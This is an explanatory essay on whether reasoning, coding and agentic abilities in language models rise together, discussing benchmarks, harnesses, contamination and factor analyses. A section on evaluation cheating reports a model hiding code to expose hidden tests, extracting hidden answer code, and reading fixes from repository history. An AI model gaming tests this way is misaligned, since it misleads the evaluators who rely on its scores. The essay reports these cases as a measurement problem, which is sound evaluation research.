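# Do reasoning, coding and agentic skills in AI models improve together?

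## What it means to say that reasoning, coding and agentic skills rise together

Large language models are computer programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of text and use them to respond to requests. The leading models solve competition mathematics problems, write software and operate other programs on a user's behalf, and accounts of their progress tend to mention these abilities together. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey written with guidance from more than 100 experts, reports continued improvement "especially in mathematics, coding, and autonomous operation". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* describes the model as combining the company's recent advances in "reasoning, coding, and agentic workflows".

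Phrases like these suggest that the three skills are a single quantity that increases with each new model. This idea, which we can call the bundle claim, could be true, but it combines at least three different claims, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

### The three skills

Reasoning here means solving multi-step problems whose answers someone can check. A contest problem might ask how many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by 3 or by 5 but not by both. There are 333 multiples of 3 and 200 multiples of 5. The 66 multiples of 15 are in both groups, so they must be subtracted from each, which leaves 401. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, has become a common test for AI models. Its problems are much harder, but they also require a series of steps, any of which can go wrong, and the grader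 checks only the whole number at the end.

Coding means writing or repairing programs. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives an invented example in which a login check lets a visitor in when the password field is empty. The model has to read the relevant files, edit them and run tests, and it succeeds if the repaired program rejects an empty password. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test, consists of 500 real problems of this sort that users and developers reported on the code-hosting site GitHub. A repair passes only if it makes the failing tests succeed and doesn't break any others.

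Agentic skill is the ability to complete a task over many steps by calling tools, reading the results and deciding what to do next. For example, to handle a refund request, a model has to confirm the customer's identity, check what the shop's policy allows, issue the refund through the shop's software and send a confirmation. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests models on cases like this. A second language model plays the customer, while the model under test receives a set of tools and a rulebook. *CAST* (2026), a paper on training agents for such tasks, describes the retail part of the test as having 115 tasks (cancellations, returns, exchanges and changes of address), a database of 1,000 orders and 15 tools, seven of which can alter the records.

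The grader in τ-bench compares the final state of the database with the state that correct handling would have produced. This catches a model that tells a customer it has booked a flight when it hasn't. But the grader accepts only outcomes that the test's designers foresaw. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task in the successor test, τ²-bench, after finding a loophole in the policy that served the customer better than the expected solution. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the test, lists original tasks that no agent can solve or that have no single correct end state.

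### How developers train and test models

Bengio and colleagues describe two broad stages in developing a model. In the first, pretraining, the model processes a very large and varied body of data, and the training procedure adjusts its weights (the strengths of the connections inside its network) so that it learns a broad range of information and patterns. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The second stage, post-training, refines the model for particular uses.

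Two methods of post-training matter for the bundle claim. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, and training makes attempts like the rewarded ones more likely. When an automatic check supplies the reward, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The contest answer, the repaired login and the refund can all be checked automatically, so developers can use RLVR to train all three skills, together or separately.

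Many recent models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This takes extra computing power each time someone uses the model.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The usual score is pass@1, the share of tasks that a model solves in a single attempt. Because the same model can succeed on one run and fail on the next, testers often average many runs. Yao and colleagues introduced a stricter measure of how often a model succeeds on all of several attempts, which is closer to what a customer wants. A model that succeeds 75% of the time gets through three attempts without a failure only about 42% of the time. In their 2024 paper, GPT-4o, then a leading model, completed fewer than half of the tasks in one attempt, and its rate of succeeding in all eight attempts at a retail task was below 25%.

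To carry out a task such as issuing a refund, a model needs software around it, called a harness. The harness passes on the model's tool calls, returns the results, and supplies prompts, memory and a loop that keeps the model going. "Scaffold" means nearly the same thing, and Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) begins with the confusion that the two words cause even among practitioners. As Anthropic points out, an agentic score reflects a model and a harness working together. Part of a rise in such a score may therefore come from better software around an unchanged model.

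### How GLM-4.5 groups the skills

*GLM-4.5* (2025), the technical report on a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes agentic, reasoning and coding abilities as "critical, interconnected capabilities" and proposes them as the measure of a truly generalist model. The team tests GLM-4.5 and several competitors on 12 benchmarks: seven for reasoning, three for agentic skill and two for coding. GLM-4.5 ranks third on the average of all 12.

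The team also prints an average for each skill, and these are more informative. Five models have all three.

| Model | Reasoning | Coding | Agentic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 70.5 | 37.2 | 43.8 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 70.0 | 49.7 | 61.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 67.7 | 50.9 | 58.1 |
| GLM-4.5-Air (a smaller version) | 64.8 | 43.8 | 55.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 64.4 | 55.5 | 54.6 |

The columns come from different tests, so scores can be compared only within a column. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks first of the five models on reasoning and last on the other two skills. Claude Opus 4 ranks last on reasoning and first on coding. Using the reasoning ranks to predict the coding ranks of these five models would have been less accurate than guessing at random.

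That is weaker evidence against the skills rising together than it seems. The five models are all strong, date from about the same time, and have reasoning averages within about six points of each other, so small differences determine their order. Similarly, height may predict little about who scores most among basketball professionals, though it predicts a good deal in the general population. How the team classifies the benchmarks also matters, because it counts LiveCodeBench, a test of programming problems, as a reasoning benchmark.

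*GLM-5* (2026), on Zhipu AI's successor model, again reports results on "agentic, reasoning, and coding" benchmarks, now eight of them. But calling the skills "interconnected" or averaging their scores together doesn't explain how they are supposed to be connected.

### Three versions of the bundle claim

The first version is that finished models' scores correlate, so a model that is good at one of the skills tends to be good at the other two. Strong correlations in a large table of models and benchmarks would confirm this, and it would be false if reasoning scores did not help predict coding scores. Correlations are most convincing among models of similar age and size, because any two abilities that have both improved over the years will correlate across a mixture of old and new models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed a much wider range of models than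 the five above in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* and found that a general factor, one statistical dimension, accounts for much of the variation in scores.

Transfer is the claim that training a model on one skill improves the others. Comparing finished models cannot establish this, since developers may have trained every model on all three skills. An experiment can, by training one copy of a model on mathematics alone, giving a second copy an equal amount of training on something neutral, and comparing the two on coding and tool use. If the first copy does better on one of these skills, that confirms transfer from mathematics to that skill. Equal performance refutes transfer for that pair, and worse performance is interference. The result may differ when the direction is reversed, so three skills give at least six possible transfer effects to test, one for each skill's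 effect on each of the others.

*GLM-4.5* reports that reinforcement learning on web search and software repair also improved general tool use and results on Terminal-Bench, where a model carries out tasks through a computer's command line. If that is right, the transfer was between similar skills, since both the training tasks and the improved ones involve tools or code. The finding leaves open whether training on contest mathematics would have had the same effect.

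In the version about pace, the skills advance at the same time and rate. This is hard to test because benchmarks don't share a unit. By OpenAI's own figures, between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 the score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a desktop computer, rose from 47.3% to 75.0%. The score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software repair, rose from 55.6% to 57.7%, and the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 92.4% to 92.8%. These unequal gains don't disprove equal pace, because GPQA Diamond had less than eight points left to gain and nobody knows how many points on a desktop test equal one point on a repair test. Confirming or refuting equal pace requires a common scale, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs for them. If one skill persistently lagged behind another on such a scale, that would count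 against the claim.

None of the three versions implies either of the others, and a toy model is the quickest way to see this. Let each developer have a budget B, spend a fixed share w of it on each skill, and get c points per unit spent, where w and c may differ between skills but are the same for all developers. The score on skill k is then

s_k = c_k × w_k × B.

Spending on coding does not improve reasoning here, so there is no transfer. The three scores still correlate perfectly across developers with different budgets, because each score is a fixed multiple of B. The correlation stays perfect even if the skills improve at different rates, because a correlation coefficient doesn't depend on how steep the slope is. For example, if c × w is three times as large for coding as for reasoning, coding gains three points for each point reasoning gains as budgets grow. If c × w is the same for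 all three skills, they improve at the same rate, still without transfer.

Conversely, training one skill can improve another even when the models that are better at one are worse at the other. Suppose each unit of training adds one point to the skill it targets and, through transfer, 0.2 points to the other. If one developer puts 90 units into mathematics and 10 into coding, its model scores 92 in mathematics and 28 in coding. If another developer does the opposite, its model scores 28 in mathematics and 92 in coding.

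Epoch AI describes the same ambiguity in terms of two possible worlds. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" one, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work, but developers improve them all because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look roughly alike in both worlds. One way to tell them apart would be to check whether scores on an unusual benchmark, one that no developer had trained for, still follow the general factor. But outsiders do not know what the models were trained on, so they cannot tell which benchmarks are unusual.

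### Who relies on the claim

Forecasters assume that these skills rise together whenever they extend the trend of a single index to predict particular abilities. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI describes as combining 39 benchmarks into one score per model, is easy to use this way. But if the skills are only loosely correlated, a rise in an index doesn't show which of them improved. For example, Zhipu AI's models rose from 42 to 50 on another composite, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, between GLM-4.7 and GLM-5. *GLM-5* credits the gain to improvements in agentic performance and in knowledge and hallucination (the tendency to state falsehoods), so a forecaster would have been wrong to interpret it as progress in mathematics.

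If the skills improve at different rates, the forecast may be right about the average but wrong by a year or more about the skill that matters. If gains on one skill don't transfer to others, the problem is subtler. The line can keep rising as long as developers pay to improve each skill separately, which Epoch AI argues they have the resources to do. But the forecast is then partly a forecast of investment, and it gives no reason to expect progress on a skill that nobody is paying to improve.

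Evaluators rely on the claim that these skills rise together when they infer a skill they have not tested from one they have. This saves work, because an agentic test needs tools, a working environment and often a simulated user, while a mathematics test needs only a list of questions and answers. But the inference can be wrong. In the *GLM-4.5* results, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the second-highest reasoning average of eight models and the lowest agentic average of ten. It came fifth of the ten on the retail cases of τ-bench, but got only 7.6% of the questions right on BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web. o3, with a slightly lower reasoning average, got 49.7%. A company choosing between the two for that kind of search by their reasoning averages would have picked the weaker one. The opposite error is more worrying for safety, because evaluators may let through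 a model with a modest reasoning score without testing what it can do with tools. Bengio and colleagues warn that agents pose heightened risks because they act on their own, which makes it harder for people to step in before something fails.

Even a strong correlation across models would not be enough to justify inferring a particular model's agentic skill from its mathematics score, because a relationship that holds well on average can be far off for a single model. A direct test is also an imperfect guide, because Bengio and colleagues find that results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. Estimating agentic skill from a mathematics score adds further uncertainty to that prediction.

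## Why tests of the three skills overlap

Even direct tests of coding seldom measure coding alone. To pass a SWE-bench task, a model has to understand the bug report, find the right files in a large repository and write a fix that works. When it fails, the score does not show which step went wrong. Most well-known tests mix reasoning, coding and agentic skills in different proportions, so scores on a "coding" test and an "agentic" test can rise and fall together simply because both depend on some of the same skills.

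### What each test requires

This table is a rough classification, and some of its entries are open to argument.

| Test | What the model has to do | Reasoning | Coding | Agentic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | Answer a contest problem in one response | Yes | No | No |
| LiveCodeBench | Write a short program for a stated problem | Yes | Yes | No |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | Answer a specialist's question unaided | Yes | No | No |
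| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Answer the same question using search or code | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |
| τ-bench | Handle a customer's request under a rulebook | Yes | No | Yes |
| SWE-bench tasks | Repair a fault in a real repository | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench | Finish a job at the command line | Yes | Usually | Yes |

AIME comes closest to testing reasoning alone. LiveCodeBench tests both reasoning and coding, because the model has to find a method before it can write the program. This is why Zhipu AI could count it as a reasoning test.

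In SWE-bench, the model receives a bug report and the repository as it stood before the fix, and its change has to pass tests that it never sees, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). This format doesn't specify any tools, but most repositories are too large to read in one go, so testers supply a harness for searching, editing and running files. The harness therefore partly determines how much agentic skill the task demands.

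Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many academic subjects. Developers often report a model's scores both without and with tools. The score without tools depends on knowledge as well as reasoning, while the score with tools also depends on how well the model searches and recognises useful results. The difference between the scores is a rough measure of how much tools help that model.

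### A calculation with three skills

Suppose a model passes a software-repair task only if it reasons correctly about the fault, writes correct code and uses its tools correctly, and that it manages these with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. If the three are independent, so that success at one makes success at the others no more or less likely, the model passes with probability

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36,

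or on 36% of tasks. Now the developer improves tool use alone, from 0.5 to 0.8. The pass rate rises to 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 57.6%. Anyone who reads the test as a coding test will see a gain of more than 21 points in coding, although the model writes code exactly as well as before. If the developer had made the coding perfect instead and left tool use at 0.5, the score would have reached only 45%.

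The assumption that failures in the three skills are independent is probably false, since a task that is hard in one way is often hard in others. If the failures overlap as much as possible, the pass rate equals the lowest of the three probabilities, and better tool use raises it from 50% to 80%. If they overlap as little as possible, better tool use raises the pass rate from 20% to 50%. The size of the gain depends on how much the failures overlap, but all of it comes from tool use.

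Overlap of this kind can also create a correlation. If a customer-service test needs only reasoning and tool use, the same improvement in tool use raises the score from 45% to 72%, using the same numbers and again assuming the skills are independent. If two models differ only in tool use, the one that is better at it would then score higher on both a coding test and an agentic test. An analyst would find coding and agentic skill rising together, even though the two models code equally well.

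### How the harness changes the score

The calculation treated tool use as a property of the model, but in a real test it also depends on the harness, which can have a very large effect on the score. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts a model into unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The model has to work out the rules and the goal by acting, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with human players. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's new flagship model scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

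The lower figure comes from the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. The two headline runs used different effort settings, but the harness accounts for nearly all the gap. At the same maximum setting, the model scored 62.7% with Standard and 98.6% with Provider Adapter.

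OpenAI had already made the case for these features in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which reports that the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. The official harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, and its oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher score, but the explanation is plausible, since a model that has to work out the game afresh at each move can't learn much from earlier moves. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness by arguing that it gives every developer's model the same minimal interface.

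Both arguments are reasonable, but comparing one kind of score with the other is misleading. Much of the press coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the first figure came from the Provider Adapter and the second from the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large gain over 7.8%.

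Testing every model in the same harness does not remove the problem, because different models do better in different harnesses. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine agentic benchmarks in 21,730 runs. On Online Mind2Web, a test of using websites, Claude models did better in the BrowserUse harness and OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct, so using either harness alone would have favoured one company's models. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, a harness made for software repair beat a general-purpose one in 11 of 12 comparisons.

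A harness can affect some parts of a task more than others. In *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test in which agents build financial spreadsheets, the accuracy of the numbers was largely stable across commercial harnesses, but the share of spreadsheets good enough to pass varied more. The harnesses may have affected the organisation and finish of the spreadsheets more than the calculations. If so, two people using the same test could disagree about which skill had improved, depending on whether they looked at accuracy or the pass rate.

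### When the model finds the answer instead of solving the task

A model can also score highly by getting round the task. In June 2026, METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same harness. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, the model revealed the hidden tests using code it had concealed in its intermediate submissions, and in another it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

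The estimate then depends on what METR does with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The largest estimate is more than 20 times the smallest, although all three use the same data. None of the three ways of handling cheating is clearly right. A model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it without cheating, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate the model's skill. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. METR considers none of the three estimates a robust measurement.

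Deciding what counts as cheating also takes judgement. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how automated searches and people flag suspicious runs, and how several reviewers then decide how to score them.

An agent that searches a repository's history and recognises the commit it needs has used its tools well, but someone reading the benchmark result will take it as evidence of coding skill. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. The original test environments contain each repository's history, which can include the fix that the model is supposed to write. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low thinking effort and on 75.0% at a very high setting.

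The team then removed the history and restricted network access, and the model's solve rate at the very high setting fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. All eight models in the study did worse in the restricted environment at their highest settings, and the drop was statistically significant for five of them individually. The drop may slightly exaggerate how much of the original score came from lookup, because GPT-5.6 Sol still tried to find answers online on 68.2% of tasks, which may have wasted effort. Even so, a substantial part of what looked like coding ability at high effort was probably retrieval.

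Kapoor and colleagues found similar behaviour when they used language models to inspect the logs of their runs. On AssistantBench, a set of web-research tasks, agents found the official answers in eight cases. Testers can also be at fault. A harness in the official τ-bench code included actual test cases among the examples it showed the model, so Kapoor and colleagues dropped it from their analysis after paying for the runs.

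### The SWE-bench audits

Even when nobody cheats, a test can reject good work or accept bad work. OpenAI has audited both software-repair tests it once recommended.

In February 2026, OpenAI reported on an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the ones that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 tasks. That rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked the tasks most likely to be flawed and did not audit the remaining 362 tasks. The flawed tasks it found make up 16.4% of the full set.

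The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was tests that require details missing from the task description. In one task, a program fails to read a certain kind of annotation in Python code. The tests import a function called "get_annotation", but the description doesn't include that name, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check for behaviour that the description leaves out. For example, one description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a change that fixed three.

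Flaws like these should hold scores down, but contamination, meaning exposure to test material during training, pushes them up. OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about the tasks. All three could reproduce the original human repair or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. In one example, Gemini needed only the task's identification number. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible as written. In one of these, the tests required an option called "edit_only", which the task description doesn't specify, and the model's chain of thought shows it recalling the option from the software's release notes.

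OpenAI therefore recommended SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers all 731 public tasks. An automated filter first flagged 286 of them. Investigator agents supervised by a researcher then judged 200 of these to be broken, or 27.4% of the 731. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their verdicts brought the number to 249, or 34.1%. Unlike in the earlier audit, these percentages refer to the whole public set, though nobody reviewed the 445 unflagged tasks as closely. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

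These counts make the best scores look odd. Frontier models' pass rate on the 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531, or 72.6%, are sound. A model scoring 80.3% passes about 587 tasks, so at least 56 of its passes are on broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete repair passes, which explains some of these passes, but the agent-assisted review put only 4.1% of the benchmark, about 30 tasks, in that category. Models may have passed the others by guessing, remembering the original repair or looking it up, or the audit itself may contain errors.

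Contamination can distort the evidence for each version of the bundle claim. If several developers train on the same public repositories, their models' coding scores may rise together because the models have memorized the same repairs. If each new generation was trained on more of the test, coding will seem to advance faster than it does. In a transfer experiment, training material that contains the answers would appear to improve coding in general.

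### Changing one thing at a time

Testers can more easily see what a score depends on if they keep the model fixed and change one condition, such as how much it thinks, which tools it has or which harness it runs in. Any change in the score then comes from that condition or from chance variation between runs. ARC Prize varied two of these conditions by running GPT-6 Astra at six effort settings in both harnesses.

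| Thinking effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the Standard harness, raising Astra's thinking effort from none to the maximum adds 27.5 points, though the score dips sharply at the low setting. In the Provider Adapter harness, the same change adds 1.9 points. The effect of thinking effort on Astra's success at these games therefore depends on the harness. The difference is partly a ceiling effect, because Astra scores 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness with effort set to none, which leaves almost no room to improve. But reaching that score without extra thinking also means Astra hardly needed it in that harness.

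Results on other agentic tests are mixed. Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher reasoning effort for three Anthropic models and OpenAI's o4-mini. Higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. In their abstract, they describe higher effort as "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", which is a stronger claim than the count supports because the 21 include ties. The high setting for the Anthropic models was also modest, at 4,096 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning.

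*OccuBench* (2026), a test of professional tasks in which a language model simulates the working environment, reports much more favourable results for extra thinking. GPT-5.2 rose from 54.7% with no extra thinking to 82.2% at its extra-high setting, while Claude Opus 4.6 rose only from 70.2% at low to 73.8% at maximum. The ranges start from different points, which may explain some of the difference. On the financial spreadsheets of *MBABench-2.0*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 86.9 at low effort to 90.1 at maximum. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) tested two agents that build statistical models. Higher effort improved performance on only some measures, and its clearest effect was on the resources the agents used.

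Sun and colleagues compared single-response tests (AIME and GPQA Diamond) with agentic ones (Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro). Higher effort often raised the total number of tasks solved, but models also failed some tasks they had solved at lower effort, and this was more apparent on the agentic tests. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at high effort and 73 at extra-high effort, losing eight tasks and gaining five. However, the team ran each agentic task only once per setting, and a follow-up with four runs per task on another benchmark found reversals about as often as chance would produce. The lost tasks are therefore weak evidence that more thinking hurts performance.

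Almost the only consistent result across these experiments is that the benefit of extra thinking varies a great deal between models and tests. If agentic performance depended mostly on reasoning, higher effort should have helped more consistently. The evidence from Kapoor and colleagues is the oldest, from 2025, and newer models may make better use of the effort setting.

Changing the effort setting also changes how many steps an agent takes, not just how long it reasons. On SWE-Bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every setting, the average number of calls to the model rose from 14.7 at low effort to 28.4 at extra high. Sun and colleagues found that the agent's steps at higher effort included more checking of its own work. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 calls with reasoning switched off, compared with 5.4 at low effort, on tasks it solved at both settings. Apparently it made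 up for thinking less by acting more. If reasoning and tool use can replace each other like this, neither contributes a fixed share of the score.

Running a test with and without tools, as in the two versions of Humanity's Last Exam, is simpler, but the difference in scores depends on both the quality of the tools and the model's ability to use them. A fairer test of agentic skill would give several models the same tools and compare how much each one's score improves.

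### Whether a test measures what its name says

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did. A questionnaire on anxiety may instead measure how willing people are to admit to it. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure, here a skill such as coding. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Oxford, applies the idea to language models.

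Kearns starts from two existing methods. Latent factor models, from psychology, explain the correlations among many scores by a small number of hidden abilities. They account for measurement error but leave out the language model's size, which affects almost everything it does. Observational scaling laws, from computer science, compress many scores into a few capability values and use these to predict performance on other tasks, but they don't account for measurement error. In Kearns's "structured capabilities" model, size influences the hidden capabilities, which in turn influence the scores, with some error.

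Kearns fitted all three methods to results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of scores for open models run by Hugging Face. The ordinary factor model produced one dominant factor that seemed to reflect mainly the size of the AI models. The structured model removed this factor and fitted the data better on measures that penalise complexity. It also predicted results on tests left out of the fitting more accurately than the scaling-law method. A strong common factor therefore doesn't prove a common skill, since large AI models may simply be better than small ones at many unrelated things.

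Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, used the same leaderboard, with more than 4,000 models and six benchmarks. They wrote down six possible structures for the abilities behind the answers and checked how well each fitted, a method called confirmatory factor analysis. One structure gives every benchmark its own unrelated ability, which is what people assume when they report each score as a separate skill. Another has a single general ability behind everything. The structure that Hardy and colleagues adopted, called a bifactor model, combines the two. For a given model and question,

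answer = a × general ability + b × benchmark-specific ability + error,

where a and b express how strongly that question depends on each ability.

The researchers judged each structure by its fit error and by how well it predicted answers left out of the fitting. Lower fit error is better, and for the predictions 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model with unrelated abilities had the worst fit error, 0.09, compared with 0.06 for a single general ability and 0.05 for the bifactor model. The bifactor model also predicted the left-out answers well, scoring 0.95. A more flexible version, which lets the benchmark-specific abilities correlate with one another, had a slightly lower fit error of 0.04 but scored only 0.77 on the left-out answers, which suggests it was fitting noise.

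So the scores overlap more than reporting them separately implies, though each benchmark also measures something of its own. Some questions remained related in ways that none of the structures could explain, perhaps because of near-duplicate questions or features of the test format. About 9% of the variation in scores was associated with who submitted the model, a larger share than was associated with its architecture. Hardy and colleagues warn against reading this as an effect of the submitters, because the category also reflects differences in training and documentation. They also found that an increase in model size could accompany better scores on one benchmark and worse scores on another.

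The two studies differ on the role of model size. Kearns treats the dominant factor as a nuisance that hides the real capabilities. Hardy and colleagues keep a general factor and find that its relationship with size is very stable once they control for other influences. Both can be right, because a general factor may correlate closely with size without being a single skill in any useful sense.

Neither analysis can show how much of a SWE-bench score reflects coding skill, because the leaderboard contains text questions and instructions but no software repair or tool use. Applying these methods to agentic tests would require results for many models under the same conditions, and few such results exist. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed earlier work on their nine benchmarks and found only two that anyone had run with the same harness on four or more of the models they were studying.

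## How strongly scores on different benchmarks move together

A simple way to compare two tests is to rank the same AI models on both and see how well the two orders agree. Spearman's rank correlation measures this. It is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if a model's place on one test is no help in guessing its place on the other. For n models without ties,

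rank correlation = 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1)),

where S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks.

For example, among the five models in the *GLM-4.5* table, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 swap first and fifth place between reasoning and coding, so each adds 4² = 16 to S, the sum of squared rank differences. o3 and GLM-4.5 add 1 each, and GLM-4.5-Air adds nothing. S is therefore 34, and the rank correlation is 1 − 6 × 34/120 = −0.7. The same calculation gives 0 for reasoning and agentic skill, and 0.3 for coding and agentic skill.

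A larger collection of models gives a very different result. Epoch AI calculated the rank correlation for every pair of benchmarks in a selection from its public database and found a median of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. The write-up gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in its summary but 15 in its methods section, which also swaps the two category medians. The summary is probably right about the medians, because it describes correlations across categories as "nearly as high" as those within them.

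The categories behind these figures don't exactly match the three skills. They are mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", so a mathematics test paired with a science test may count as crossing categories, and agentic tests have no category of their own. Some pairs of tests have only five models in common. Five models can be ranked in 120 orders, 14 of which give a correlation of 0.7 or more, so two unrelated tests would correlate that strongly about 12% of the time. The median of more than 100 pairs is much less affected by chance than the result for any single pair.

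### From pairs of tests to a general factor

Principal component analysis condenses all these pairs into a few dimensions. It looks for the weighted sum of the test scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. That sum is the first component. The second captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on. If k tests all correlate with one another at r, and each has the same spread of scores, the first component holds a share of

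(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

of the total variation. Ten tests that correlate at 0.7 give 73%. Four tests with the same correlation give 78%, and four completely unrelated tests still give 25%, so a high share means less when it comes from a handful of tests.

In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI found that the first component accounts for about half the variation in the data behind its index. The weights it lists are all positive and fairly even. They include 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, 0.29 for the coding test Aider polyglot, 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified and 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The analyst then used parallel analysis to compare the components with those from a same-sized table of random numbers. The first component was far larger than chance would produce, and the second was borderline.

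Factor analysis, the approach behind the latent factor models described earlier, explains only the variation that tests share, whereas a principal component can also include variation specific to a single test. A test's loading is the strength of its connection to a factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks, using scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models. It found a single factor that accounts for 75% of the total variation, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. With only one factor, the square of a test's loading is the share of its variation that the factor explains, so the factor explains at least 58% of the variation in each benchmark.

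The gap between a half and three-quarters probably comes more from the data than from the models. Epoch AI's collection is more varied, with tests on video and on a factory-building game, and some of its scores come from outside testers who use different harnesses. Both would tend to weaken the correlations.

### Why earlier studies disagreed about the number of factors

The idea of a general factor comes from research on human intelligence. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, with an average correlation of about 0.45 to 0.50. The largest factor typically accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in scores.

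The researchers who first applied factor analysis to language models reached different conclusions. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) studied 29 models on 27 tasks and found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks. They settled on three factors that together explained about 82% of the variation, and interpreted them as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). The three factors fitted the data poorly, as the team expected with so few models, but a second method better suited to small samples produced similar groups of tasks.

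Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found that one general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores across 591 models and 12 tests. They also found a smaller factor for knowledge and reading. The models came from a public repository where people upload many slightly altered copies of the same model, so the researchers removed near-duplicates from an initial list of 3,862 entries. Less strictly filtered samples of 1,599 and 2,415 models gave similar results.

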